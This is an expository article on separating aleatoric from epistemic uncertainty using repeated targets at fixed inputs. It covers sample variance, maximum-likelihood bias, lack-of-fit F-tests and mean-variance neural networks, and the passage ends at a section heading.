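# How Repeated Targets at Fixed Inputs Separate Aleatoric from Epistemic Uncertainty

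## Noise in the data and lack of knowledge

A machine-learning model can be uncertain about a prediction for two reasons. The outcome may vary by chance, even when the model's inputs stay the same. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, after the Latin word for dice. Or the model may not have learned how outcomes depend on its inputs, because it saw too few examples or because its mathematical form cannot express the true relation. This is epistemic uncertainty, after the Greek word for knowledge. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, trace both terms from the history of probability into the modelling literature of the 1990s and then into work on neural networks.

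The distinction matters in practice because more data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. Gruber and colleagues cite experiments in which labelling inputs with high epistemic uncertainty improved a model more than labelling inputs at random, while adding inputs with high aleatoric uncertainty did not help. Choosing useful data therefore requires telling the two kinds apart, and a direct way to start is to observe the outcome more than once at the same input.

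Suppose a model gives each of two coins a 50 per cent chance of landing heads on the next toss. One is an ordinary coin, known to be fair. The other is a trick coin with either two heads or two tails, each equally likely, and nobody has looked at it yet. A single toss of the trick coin reveals how every later toss will land, so all the uncertainty about it is epistemic. The uncertainty about the fair coin is all aleatoric, because even a thousand tosses would not make the next one more predictable. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses a closely related example, in which a predictor may answer 50 per cent because it has identified a fair coin or because it cannot distinguish two coins with opposite biases.

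Most cases mix aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, consider a coin of completely unknown bias, where every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Averaging over these possibilities gives a 50 per cent chance of heads. Repeated tosses would gradually reveal the bias, but the next toss would stay uncertain unless the coin always landed on the same side.

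### The distribution of the target

The input x is whatever the model receives, such as an image, a patient's record, or the settings of an instrument. The target y is the outcome the model must predict. In most applications, x determines only a probability distribution over the possible values of y, written p(y|x) and called the conditional distribution of the target given the input. Gruber and colleagues stress that this distribution belongs to the process that generates the data and does not depend on the choice of model. A linear regression and a large neural network trained on the same data estimate the same p(y|x).

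Two numbers summarise the distribution at each input. The conditional mean, μ(x), is the average target over an endless series of independent observations at x. The noise variance, σ²(x), is the average squared distance of those targets from μ(x):

μ(x) = E[Y | x]

σ²(x) = E[(Y − μ(x))² | x]

Here E is an average over the distribution, and Y is a target not yet observed. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, a coin with probability p of heads has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The variance is 0.25 for the fair coin and zero for the trick coin, whether it always lands heads or always lands tails.

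Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of the target that remains when the input is fixed and its target distribution is fully known. For numerical targets, the variance σ²(x) measures this spread. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the target distribution itself, due to limited data or an inadequate model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide it into model uncertainty and approximation uncertainty. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right form. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relation will be wrong somewhere however many points one collects. Approximation uncertainty comes from limited data. Even a curve of the right form will be wrong if it is fitted to only ten points, because they do not determine it exactly.

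Variance is one convenient measure of spread. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that the choice of measure follows from how one penalises mistakes. Squared error leads to variance, and a logarithmic penalty on predicted probabilities leads to entropy, the usual measure for categories. A mean and a variance also don't show whether the targets form separate clusters. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg et al., 2017) uses artificial data in which the target is 10 sin(x) half the time and 10 cos(x) the other half, plus noise of variance 1. At x = 0, the targets cluster around 0 and 10. Their mean is 5, a value that almost never occurs, and their variance is 26, nearly all of which comes from the distance between the clusters.

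The noise may or may not depend on the input. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) uses the example of measuring tables with a ruler to illustrate aleatoric uncertainty. Repeated readings of the same table differ slightly because the markings never line up perfectly with the edge. If the readings scatter by about a millimetre for every table, the noise is homoscedastic, meaning that σ² is constant. If long tables force the person to lay the ruler end to end several times, small slips add up and the readings scatter more for long tables. The noise is then heteroscedastic, meaning that σ²(x) changes with x. Distance sensors that time reflected light also have heteroscedastic noise, because their errors grow with range.

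When noise is homoscedastic, a model has to estimate only one noise level, and observations from the whole input space can contribute to the estimate. Heteroscedastic noise requires the model to learn the noise level as a function of the input, and observations at one input help estimate the noise at another only to the extent that the two inputs are similar.

### Splitting the error of a prediction

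Suppose a trained model outputs a single number f(x), and one judges it by its squared distance from a new target at x. The error Y − f(x) has two parts: the distance from the target to the true mean, Y − μ(x), and the distance from the true mean to the prediction, μ(x) − f(x). Squaring their sum gives the square of each part plus twice their product. The product averages to zero, because μ(x) − f(x) is a fixed number at a given x, while Y − μ(x) is on average zero by the definition of the mean. What remains is

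E[(Y − f(x))² | x] = σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²

*DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) gives the expected squared error at an input x as σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))², where σ²(x) is the noise variance, f(x) is the prediction and μ(x) is the true mean. The paper states this for Gaussian noise, but it holds for any noise with finite variance. The first term is aleatoric and would remain even for a perfect predictor, one with f(x) = μ(x). The second is epistemic and includes error from both a shortage of data and a model of the wrong form. Suppose a laboratory test has a noise variance of 4 and a model's prediction is 3 units away from the true mean. The expected squared error is 4 + 9 = 13, and better training could reduce it to 4 but no lower. An error of 13 alone does not show how much the model can improve, because a perfect predictor would have the same error on a test with a noise variance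 of 13.

The gap is also something the model cannot simply compute, because μ(x) is unknown. The usual substitute is to consider many versions of the model that fit the data about equally well and to see how far they differ. In a Bayesian neural network, the parameters θ (the network's adjustable weights) have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. An ensemble, a set of networks trained separately, serves as a rougher version of the same thing. Each setting of θ gives its own mean μ(x; θ) and its own noise variance σ²(x; θ). The law of total variance then splits the variance of the combined prediction:

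Var(Y | x) = E[σ²(x; θ)] + Var[μ(x; θ)]

The average and the variance on the right are taken over the possible values of θ, and Var(Y | x) here is the variance the model predicts, which may differ from the true σ²(x). Depeweg and colleagues treat the average noise variance as the aleatoric part and the variance of the means as the epistemic part. If two equally weighted networks predict means of 8 and 12, with noise variances of 4 and 6 respectively, the aleatoric part is 5, the epistemic part is 4 and the total is 9.

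Applied to the coins, the law separates what the 50 per cent forecast had merged:

| Coin | Average noise variance (aleatoric) | Variance of the mean (epistemic) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Two-headed or two-tailed | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Any bias equally plausible | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.25 |

The two formulas are easy to confuse. The squared-error split compares a prediction with real outcomes, whereas both terms in the law of total variance are the model's own estimates. If the true mean were as likely to take each value as the model's distribution implies, and f(x) were the average of the μ(x; θ), then the expected squared gap between f(x) and the true mean would equal the variance of the means. These conditions are not guaranteed. When all the networks in an ensemble fail in the same systematic way, their disagreement does not reveal the failure, as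 Lahlou and colleagues point out, so the variance term is small while the gap is large.

Still, the model-based split can be useful when the model is reasonable. Depeweg and colleagues tested an entropy-based version on artificial data with heteroscedastic noise and 750 points concentrated in three regions of the input. Estimated epistemic uncertainty rose where points were scarce, as it should, but total uncertainty did not identify those regions. They then had a model choose which points to observe next. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty gave clearly better predictions than choosing by total uncertainty on two of three problems, and about the same on the third. These results show that the separation can help, but they are little evidence of how often it does, because the problems were small toy examples.

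### What "irreducible" means

Textbooks often define aleatoric uncertainty as irreducible and epistemic uncertainty as reducible. These definitions work only if "irreducible" means that more data of the same kind, with the same inputs recorded, would not reduce the uncertainty. Changing which inputs are recorded can still reduce the noise.

Dice are the standard example. To a model that knows only that someone is rolling a fair die, the result is pure noise. Gruber and colleagues observe that if one could measure the die's starting position and every movement, the roll would become predictable and no aleatoric uncertainty would be left. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with two classes of object that overlap when described by one feature and separate cleanly once a second is added. The law of total variance expresses this too. If z is an additional measurement, then

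σ²(x) = E[σ²(x, Z) | x] + Var[μ(x, Z) | x]

The last term is variation that looked like noise only because nobody had recorded z. Recording z makes that variation part of the relation the model has to learn. But a relation with more inputs is harder to fit and usually takes more data, so epistemic uncertainty tends to go up as aleatoric uncertainty goes down.

The term "reducible" needs a similar condition. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case that carries over easily to the coins. If all the training data come from tosses of the fair coin, a million more of those tosses give no information about how the trick coin will land, but one toss of the trick coin settles the question completely. The uncertainty is epistemic by any reasonable standard, yet no amount of data of the same kind removes it. Researchers dispute how far such cases undermine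 the two-way division, but the definitions given above still hold, because they refer to the target distribution at a stated input and do not depend on whether further data would reduce the uncertainty.

### Holding the input fixed

A function returns one value for each input, so no function of x can explain the variation among independent observations of the target at the same x. A larger network or longer training would not help. The spread of these repeated observations therefore estimates the noise variance σ²(x) without a model of how y depends on x. Experimenters have long used this method, and King, Parker and Bzik (2022), in *Estimating Pure-Error from Near Replicates in Design of Experiments*, describe exact repeats as giving a "model-independent estimate of experimental error". Lahlou and colleagues use the squared-error split to find the epistemic part, subtracting the noise variance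 from an estimate of the predictor's expected squared error at x. In the two-coin example, two tosses of the fair coin differ half the time, while two tosses of the trick coin always match.

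## What repeated targets at one input measure

If heads count as 1 and tails as 0, the squared difference between two tosses of the fair coin averages 0.5, and half of that is the coin's noise variance, 0.25. The same calculation correctly gives zero for the trick coin. This method works for any target with a finite variance, because half the squared difference is the sample variance of two observations.

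### The sample variance and its divisor

Suppose we observe n independent targets y₁, ..., yₙ at a single input x. Their sample mean ȳ estimates the true mean μ(x). If we knew μ(x), the average of the squared distances (yᵢ − μ(x))² would be an unbiased estimate of the noise variance σ², meaning that it would equal σ² on average over many repetitions of the experiment. In practice we know only ȳ, and measuring the spread around ȳ instead underestimates σ² on average, because the sum of squared distances from ȳ is smaller than the sum from any other number, including μ(x).

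To find the size of the shortfall, write each target's distance from the true mean as yᵢ − μ = (yᵢ − ȳ) + (ȳ − μ), then square both sides and add up over the n targets. The product terms cancel, because the deviations yᵢ − ȳ sum to zero. What remains is

Σ(yᵢ − μ)² = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² + n(ȳ − μ)²

The left side averages nσ². On the right, the sum of n independent targets has variance nσ², and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so ȳ has variance σ²/n and the last term averages σ². That leaves an average of (n − 1)σ² for the sum of squares around ȳ. Dividing this sum by n − 1 therefore gives an unbiased estimate:

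s² = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² / (n − 1)

Statisticians call n − 1 the degrees of freedom of the estimate, because the n deviations must sum to zero and any n − 1 of them therefore determine the last one. The standard international guide to measurement uncertainty (JCGM, 2008) gives the same formula for repeated readings under the same conditions. For the targets 4, 6, 5 and 5, the mean is 5 and the squared deviations add up to 2, so s² is 2/3, or about 0.667. Dividing by 4 instead of 3 would give 0.5.

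With two targets the formula becomes very simple. Each target lies half the difference away from the mean, so the squared deviations sum to (y₁ − y₂)²/2, and the divisor is 1. One can also derive this case without the sample mean. Write the targets as y₁ = μ + ε₁ and y₂ = μ + ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are the noise in each. The true mean cancels when one subtracts, and

E[(y₁ − y₂)²] = E[ε₁²] + E[ε₂²] − 2E[ε₁ε₂] = σ² + σ² − 0 = 2σ²

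The product term is zero because the two targets are independent. An error common to both would cancel in the subtraction, so the difference would not show it. The derivation does not require Gaussian noise.

Medical researchers use pairs in this way to find the error of an instrument. *Measurement error* (Bland and Altman, 1996), in the *Statistics Notes* series, describes the common design in which each patient is measured twice. Patients have different true values, but the calculation uses only the difference between each patient's two readings. The estimated noise variance is Σdᵢ²/(2m), where dᵢ is the difference for patient i and m is the number of patients. Suppose three patients give readings of 10 and 12, 31 and 30, and 20 and 23. The squared differences are 4, 1 and 9, so the estimate is 14/6, or about 2.3, even though the patients differ from one another by up to about 20 units.

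### Why maximum likelihood gives too small a variance

Maximum likelihood, the most common way to fit a statistical model, chooses the parameter values under which the observed data would be most probable. For n Gaussian targets at one input, the logarithm of that probability is, up to a constant,

−(n/2) log σ² − Σ(yᵢ − μ)² / (2σ²)

The likelihood is largest at μ = ȳ for any value of σ². Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero then gives a variance of Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²/n. The sum averages (n − 1)σ², as found above, so the maximum-likelihood variance averages (n − 1)/n times the true variance. On average, it is 10 per cent too low at n = 10 and half the true variance at n = 2. At n = 1 it is always zero, because the fitted mean equals the only target.

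A larger dataset removes the bias only if it includes more measurements of each quantity. Neyman and Scott (1948), in *Consistent Estimates Based on Partially Consistent Observations*, considered an apparatus that measures many different quantities a few times each, always with the same noise variance σ². Each new quantity has its own unknown mean, and fitting that mean uses up part of the new information. With n measurements of each quantity, the maximum-likelihood variance converges to (n − 1)/n times the true value as the number of quantities grows, so with pairs it converges to half of σ². *The Epic Story of Maximum Likelihood* (2008) traces the example to a 1938 letter in which the statistician Abraham Wald told Neyman of a more complicated case where maximum likelihood fails.

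Neyman and Scott knew that dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects this particular case, but their point was that maximum likelihood does not make the correction by itself. *The typicality principle and its implications for statistics and data science* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general remedy, which penalises parameter values under which the observed data would look unusual. In Gaussian models, the penalty can come from a test of whether the residual sum of squares has a plausible size. Such a test would easily detect the error for pairs. With 1,000 pairs, the sum of squared deviations divided by the true σ² should be about 1,000, give or take 45, but the same sum divided by the maximum-likelihood variance is exactly 2,000.

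For a single pair with Gaussian noise, the biased maximum-likelihood estimate has a lower average squared error than the unbiased estimate, 0.75σ⁴ compared with 2σ⁴, because halving the estimate also reduces its scatter. Averaging over many pairs removes this advantage, since it reduces the scatter but not the bias. With 1,000 pairs, the unbiased estimate is typically within about 4.5 per cent of σ², while the maximum-likelihood estimate is still about 50 per cent too low. One should average variances rather than standard deviations, because the square root of a single pair's s² is about 20 per cent below σ on average, even though s² is unbiased.

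### What more repeats improve

More repeats reduce the error in the estimated mean ȳ, whose variance is σ²/n, but they don't change the noise variance σ². The typical error of ȳ, in the target's units, is σ/√n. Fisher (1925), in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, calls this result the fundamental proposition behind the statistical treatment of means.

If a laboratory test has a noise variance σ² of 4, the mean ȳ of n = 16 repeats on one sample has a variance of σ²/n = 0.25. Using ȳ to predict the next result gives an expected squared error of σ² + σ²/n, which is 4.25 after 16 repeats and 4.01 after 400. The aleatoric part stays at 4, while the epistemic part, σ²/n, tends to zero as n grows. If s is the sample standard deviation, an error bar of length s/√n therefore shows how well we know the mean, and a much wider one of length s shows where the next result is likely to fall.

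The estimate s² also has an error of its own. For Gaussian noise, the sum of squared deviations divided by σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of n − 1 squared standard Gaussian variables. Its mean is n − 1 and its variance is 2(n − 1). It follows that s² has variance 2σ⁴/(n − 1), and its standard error as a fraction of σ² is

√(2/(n − 1))

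| Targets at the input | Standard error of the mean, as a share of σ | Standard error of s², as a share of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 141% |
| 10 | 32% | 47% |
| 50 | 14% | 20% |
| 201 | 7% | 10% |

A single pair is thus a very imprecise measure of the noise at its input. About a quarter of Gaussian pairs give an estimate below a tenth of the true variance, because the two targets land close together by chance. JCGM's guide gives smaller relative errors, 24 per cent for 10 observations and 10 per cent for 50, because they refer to the standard deviation s, whose relative error is roughly half that of the corresponding variance.

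A poor estimate of the variance also makes it harder to estimate the uncertainty in the mean. If we knew σ, a 95 per cent interval for the mean would be ȳ ± 1.96σ/√n. When we use s instead, we must replace 1.96 with a multiplier from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the error in s. This multiplier is 2.26 for ten targets and 12.7 for two.

Noise with more frequent extreme values increases the relative error of s². For any noise with a finite fourth moment, the squared relative error is 2/(n − 1) plus the excess kurtosis divided by n. Excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are, and it is zero for a Gaussian and 3 for a Laplace distribution. With ten targets, the relative error is 47 per cent for Gaussian noise and 72 per cent for Laplace noise.

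If several inputs have the same noise variance σ², one can estimate it by adding up the squared deviations of the targets from each input's own mean and dividing by the total degrees of freedom, which is N − c for N targets at c different inputs. Two targets at each of 200 inputs give 200 degrees of freedom, so they estimate σ² as precisely as 201 targets at one input. JCGM recommends a pooled variance for well-understood measurement processes because it gives a better estimate of the mean's error than a few repeats alone.

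Pooling is risky when the noise is heteroscedastic, because it then estimates only an average of the different variances. The lecture notes in the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* warn that measurement error may grow with the quantity measured and that some people may vary more than others. For pairs, Bland and Altman suggest plotting the size of each difference against the mean of its pair and looking for a trend. This plot can reveal noise that grows with the mean, but it would miss noise that varies with some other feature of the input.

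### Separating noise from a poor fit

Repeats at several inputs also make it possible to check a model of how the mean depends on x. Let yᵢⱼ be the j-th target at input xᵢ, let ȳᵢ be the mean of the nᵢ targets there, and let f be the fitted model. The residual, the distance from a target to the model's prediction, has two parts:

yᵢⱼ − f(xᵢ) = (yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ) + (ȳᵢ − f(xᵢ))

On squaring and summing over all targets, the products cancel for the same reason as before, and

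Σ(yᵢⱼ − f(xᵢ))² = Σ(yᵢⱼ − ȳᵢ)² + Σ nᵢ(ȳᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

The sum of squares around the sample means is pure error. The sum of squared gaps between those means and the model's predictions is lack of fit, which SAS's *Testing for Lack of Fit* also calls "bias" error. Changing f does not affect the pure error, because f does not appear in it.

This equation resembles the earlier split of expected squared error into σ² and (f − μ)², with the sample mean in place of the unknown true mean. But sample means are noisy too, so they will differ from the model's predictions even if the model is exactly right. The gaps indicate a real misfit only if they are larger than noise alone would produce.

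The comparison uses mean squares, which are sums of squares divided by their degrees of freedom. Pure error has N − c degrees of freedom. Lack of fit has c − p, where p is the number of fitted parameters, because c sample means are available and the fit uses up p of them. Penn State's *The Lack of Fit F-test When There Are Replicates* gives the average of each mean square for a straight line, where p = 2. The pure-error mean square averages σ² whether or not the line is right. The lack-of-fit mean square averages

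σ² + Σ nᵢ(μᵢ − ℓᵢ)² / (c − 2)

where μᵢ is the true mean at xᵢ and ℓᵢ is the value there of the best straight line through the true means. The added term is zero when the relation is straight and positive otherwise. The ratio of the two mean squares, F, should therefore be near 1 for an adequate model and larger for a poor one. If the noise is independent and Gaussian with constant variance, F follows a known distribution when the model is right, so one can find the threshold that it would exceed in only 5 per cent of such experiments.

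The test grew out of a dispute over how to judge a regression curve. Aldrich's account in *Fisher and Regression* (2005) starts with Evgeny Slutsky, an economist in Kiev who in 1913 proposed comparing the mean of each group of repeats with the curve and scaling each squared gap by that group's variance. Karl Pearson warned that the method could give very misleading results, and published his own version in 1916. Fisher (1922), in *The goodness of fit of regression formulae*, pooled the variances within groups and derived the exact distribution of the resulting statistic. According to Aldrich, Fisher mainly objected that neither Slutsky nor Pearson had adjusted the degrees of freedom for the fitted parameters.

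Fisher's textbook shows how sensitive the test can be. It uses eye-facet counts, on a roughly logarithmic scale, from fruit flies raised at nine temperatures, and tests whether the mean count changes linearly with temperature. The line accounts for about 97 per cent of the variation between the nine temperature means. The remaining sum of squares is 396 on 7 degrees of freedom, a mean square of about 57, while the variance within temperatures is only about 4.7. F is therefore about 12, against a threshold near 2. The departure from a straight line is small but clearly real, because several hundred flies leave very little noise in each mean. Fisher notes that the same sums of squares would mean something different if they came from 90 temperatures. The 396 would then have 88 degrees of freedom, giving a mean square of 4.5, no larger than noise would produce.

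### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter measures four targets at each of three inputs and fits the straight line 2.667 + x by least squares.

| x | Targets | Mean | Sample variance | Value on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8, 2.2, 2.0, 2.0 | 2 | 0.027 | 2.667 |
| 1 | 4, 6, 5, 5 | 5 | 0.667 | 3.667 |
| 2 | 2, 6, 4, 4 | 4 | 2.667 | 4.667 |

The squared deviations around the three means sum to 0.08, 2 and 8, so pure error is 10.08. It has 9 degrees of freedom, because there are 12 targets and three means. The means differ from the line by −0.667, 1.333 and −0.667. The squares of these differences sum to 2.667, and each mean averages four targets, so lack of fit is 4 × 2.667 = 10.67. It has 1 degree of freedom, because there are three means and the line has two parameters.

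| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of fit | 10.67 | 1 | 10.67 |
| Pure error | 10.08 | 9 | 1.12 |
| All residuals | 20.75 | 10 | 2.07 |

F is 10.67/1.12, or about 9.5, well above the 5 per cent threshold of 5.12. A straight line is probably the wrong form.

Estimating the noise variance from all the residuals around the line, without using the repeats, gives 2.07, nearly twice the pure-error estimate of 1.12, because it counts the line's misfit as noise. The expected mean squares also give an estimate of the misfit. Subtracting 1.12 from 10.67 leaves 9.55, which estimates the sum of nᵢ(μᵢ − ℓᵢ)² over the three inputs. Dividing by the 12 targets gives an average squared gap of about 0.8 between the true means and the best straight line. This estimate of the epistemic part is very uncertain because it rests on 1 degree of freedom.

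The curve 2 + 5x − 2x² passes through all three sample means, so it has no lack of fit. Its residual sum of squares is 10.08, the smallest that any function of x can achieve on these data. The line explains 28 per cent of the total variation in the 12 targets, and no function of x could explain more than 65 per cent. The statistics program JMP reports this maximum as "Max RSq" (JMP, *Lack of Fit Report*, 2021).

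With three parameters and three inputs, however, the curve leaves no degrees of freedom for lack of fit, so these data can't test it. The same problem arises with neural networks, which usually have far more parameters than there are repeated inputs. One way around it is to fix the network before collecting new repeats. Fisher covers the case where a hypothesis specifies every mean in advance, which leaves all c degrees of freedom available. At any one input, (ȳ − f)² exceeds the true squared gap by σ²/n on average, so subtracting s²/n gives an unbiased estimate of the squared gap. This estimate can be negative when the gap is small.

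A low F would not have proved the line correct. For example, with 1 degree of freedom each for lack of fit and pure error, the 5 per cent threshold is 161, and only an enormous misfit would push F above it. The test also covers only the inputs in the experiment, so a curve could agree with the true means at 0, 1 and 2 and still be badly wrong at 1.5.

The test assumes that the noise variance is the same at all three inputs, but the sample variances are 0.027, 0.667 and 2.667. Some disagreement is normal, because a variance estimated from four targets has a relative standard error of 82 per cent. However, the largest variance here is 100 times the smallest, and if the noise were Gaussian with constant variance, a ratio that extreme would occur only about once in a hundred such experiments. The pooled value of 1.12 therefore describes the noise poorly at every input. It is about 40 times the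 sample variance at x = 0 and less than half the sample variance at x = 2.

Slutsky's original approach gives each input its own variance. Refitting the line with more weight on the precise means, and dividing each squared gap by the estimated variance of its mean, gives a statistic of 11.9. The 5 per cent threshold would be 3.84 if the three variances were known exactly, and a standard approximation that allows for their imprecision raises it to about 6. So the evidence against the straight line does not depend on equal variances, although the single noise estimate of 1.12 does. Slutsky assumed a common variance in an example on rye prices, where the groups were too small to show whether the variances differed.

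### Why the split needs a second target

If every input has only one target, each sample mean equals that target, so pure error is zero with zero degrees of freedom, and the formula for s² becomes 0/0. The whole residual counts as lack of fit, and there is no separate estimate of the noise to compare it with. NIST's *How can I test whether any significant terms are missing or misspecified*, a handbook page from the US standards agency, gives this as the main reason experimental design emphasizes replication so heavily. According to JMP's *Lack of Fit* (2026), the program omits the lack-of-fit report when no inputs repeat. Neyman and Scott similarly wrote about the related problem of fitting a line when both variables contain measurement error. Apart from a special situation studied by Wald, they wrote, at least two measurements of each quantity appear to be necessary.

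Suppose the experimenter in the worked example had recorded only the first target at each input: 1.8, 4 and 2. The best straight line is 2.5 + 0.1x, and its squared residuals add up to 2.94 on 1 degree of freedom. These targets are compatible with a straight relation and a noise variance of around 2.94, but also with a noiseless curve through all three points. Fitting a more flexible model would produce the curve without showing which explanation is correct. A second target at x = 1 would have ruled out the noiseless curve, because the next value there was 6.

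## Networks that predict a mean and a variance

A sample variance estimates the noise only at inputs with repeated targets. A mean-variance network estimates the noise variance as a function of the input, much as ordinary regression estimates the mean, so it also gives an estimate at inputs with one target or none. Nix and Weigend (1994) introduced the design in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, and Kendall and Gal (2017) popularised it in deep learning with *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) calls it the de facto standard.

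### From one input to two outputs

Suppose a network estimates the distance to an object in a photograph. Its first layers turn the input x into a list of numbers called features. One output layer combines these features into a predicted mean, m(x). A second output layer combines them into a number a(x), which can be positive or negative, and a fixed function converts a(x) into a positive predicted variance, v(x). The outputs m(x) and v(x) are the network's estimates of the true mean μ and the true noise variance σ².

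An exponential, v = exp(a), or a softplus, v = log(1 + exp(a)), usually converts the network's output a into the variance v. With the exponential, a is the logarithm of the variance. The two functions are nearly equal when a is very negative, but an output of 10 gives a variance of about 22,000 with the exponential and about 10 with the softplus. Nix and Weigend chose the exponential. Kendall and Gal also have the network predict the log variance, so that the training loss multiplies by exp(−a) instead of dividing by a variance that might be zero.

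Designs differ in how much the two outputs share. Nix and Weigend gave the variance output its own hidden layer, which took both the input and the features used to predict the mean. They got worse results when they attached the variance output directly to the mean's features. Most modern versions still just add a second output to a shared network, as Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2023) note in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks*. Sharing avoids learning the same features twice. In an image model, for example, both outputs probably need the same edge detectors, and Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022) point out in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* that a separate variance network would have to relearn them.

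The drawback is that the noise may depend on something the mean does not. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with artificial data in which one input variable determines the mean and another determines the noise. A network trained only to predict the mean may discard the second variable, and a variance output later added to its last layer could not recover it.

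The same design works when the target is a list of numbers. *Heteroscedastic Neural Surrogate Modeling for Robust and Rapid Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes a network for fusion experiments. The network has four shared hidden layers and predicts a mean and a log variance for every channel of a light spectrum. A single variance for the whole spectrum would miss the noise spikes at its edges.

### The Gaussian loss

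The usual training loss comes from assuming that the target at each input is Gaussian. If its mean is m and its variance is v, the probability density of observing y is

(2πv)^(−1/2) exp(−(y − m)² / (2v))

For independent targets, maximum likelihood means maximising the product of their densities, or equivalently minimising the sum of their negative logarithms. Leaving out the constant ½ log 2π, each target contributes

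L = ½ [log v + (y − m)²/v]

This is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood. If v were constant across inputs, only the squared error would affect the choice of m, and training would reduce to ordinary least squares.

As the variance v increases, the log v term grows and the squared-residual term shrinks. If a prediction misses its target by 3, the loss is 4.5 at a variance of 1, falls to its minimum of 1.6 at a variance of 9, which equals the squared residual, and rises to 2.3 at a variance of 100. The log v term therefore prevents the network from lowering its loss by predicting an enormous variance everywhere.

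Training adjusts the network using the gradients of the loss:

∂L/∂m = (m − y)/v

∂L/∂v = (v − (y − m)²)/(2v²)

Each gradient descent step moves the mean towards the target. It also raises the variance v if the squared residual is larger than v and lowers it if the squared residual is smaller. The squared residual takes the place of a variance label, so the network can learn a variance from data that contain only inputs and targets. Nix and Weigend describe this as "inventing" a target for the variance output.

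A single squared residual is a very noisy label, but its average is informative. By the squared-error split, (y − m)² averages σ² + (μ − m)² over repeated observations at x, so the expected loss there is

E[L] = ½ [log v + (σ² + (μ − m)²)/v]

The loss is smallest at m = μ and v = σ². This holds for any noise with finite variance, even though the loss is derived by assuming Gaussian noise. But if the predicted mean is wrong, the best v is σ² + (μ − m)², which counts the error in the mean as noise.

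The gradient for the mean is divided by v, so noisy targets get less weight. Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity, with noise variances of 1 and 100. The plain average of their readings has a variance of 25.25, while an average weighted by 1/variance has a variance of 0.99, slightly better than the better instrument alone. Sluijterman and colleagues argue that a network's mean estimate should benefit in the same way. *Halo* (2026) reports such a benefit in time-series forecasting, where predicting a variance improved forecasts of the mean or median.

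Kendall and Gal's results on estimating depth from single photographs are more mixed. They used a version of the loss based on absolute errors. On Make3D, an outdoor dataset, adding the variance output reduced the average relative error from 0.167 to 0.149, but the root-mean-square error barely changed, from 3.92 to 3.93. This pattern makes sense if the network gave less weight to distant objects, where it predicted more noise and where errors in metres tend to be largest. Seitzer and colleagues show that the weighting can also do harm early in training, when a large residual may only mean that the network has not yet learned that region.

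### The best variance with and without repeats

To see what the loss can learn from repeats, suppose the network is flexible enough to choose m and v at each input independently. With n targets at one input, the total loss there is

½ [n log v + Σ(yᵢ − m)²/v]

As before, the loss is lowest when the predicted mean m equals the sample mean ȳ and the predicted variance v equals the maximum-likelihood estimate Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²/n, which on average is (n − 1)/n times the true variance. For the earlier targets 4, 6, 5 and 5, the network would predict a mean of 5 and a variance of 0.5.

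The loss has a lower limit here because the four targets differ. No choice of m brings their sum of squared residuals below 2, and as the variance v shrinks, 2/v grows much faster than log v falls. At m = 5, the average loss per target is 0.15 when v = 0.5 and 22.7 when v = 0.01.

With one target, the network can set m = y and remove the second term. The remaining term, ½ log v, is −2.3 at v = 0.01 and −6.9 at v = 10⁻⁶, and it falls without limit as v approaches zero, so the loss has no minimum. Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019) note in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* that a single target gives a maximum-likelihood variance only if the mean μ is already known. The estimate is then (y − μ)², which has one degree of freedom.

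One unrepeated input is enough to cause the problem, even if every other input has repeats, because the total loss is a sum and a single term can lower it without limit. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, prove that the loss has no finite minimiser when the mean and variance functions are fully flexible. Penalising the complexity of only one function still leaves the loss unbounded, so both need a penalty.

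Identical repeats cause the same problem, and they are common when an instrument rounds its readings. In one experiment, rounding alone could produce errors of up to 0.5, so Nix and Weigend did not allow the squared errors used as variance targets to fall below 0.25. Some targets come with a known measurement variance δ², as in the particle-physics data of *Determination of the HERA coherent diffractive J/ψ production cross section* (2025). The network there predicts only the additional variance v, and the loss uses δ² + v as the total variance. The loss therefore cannot fall below ½ log δ², which keeps training stable, but a single target is still not enough to determine how much noise there is beyond δ².

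### Nearby inputs as approximate repeats

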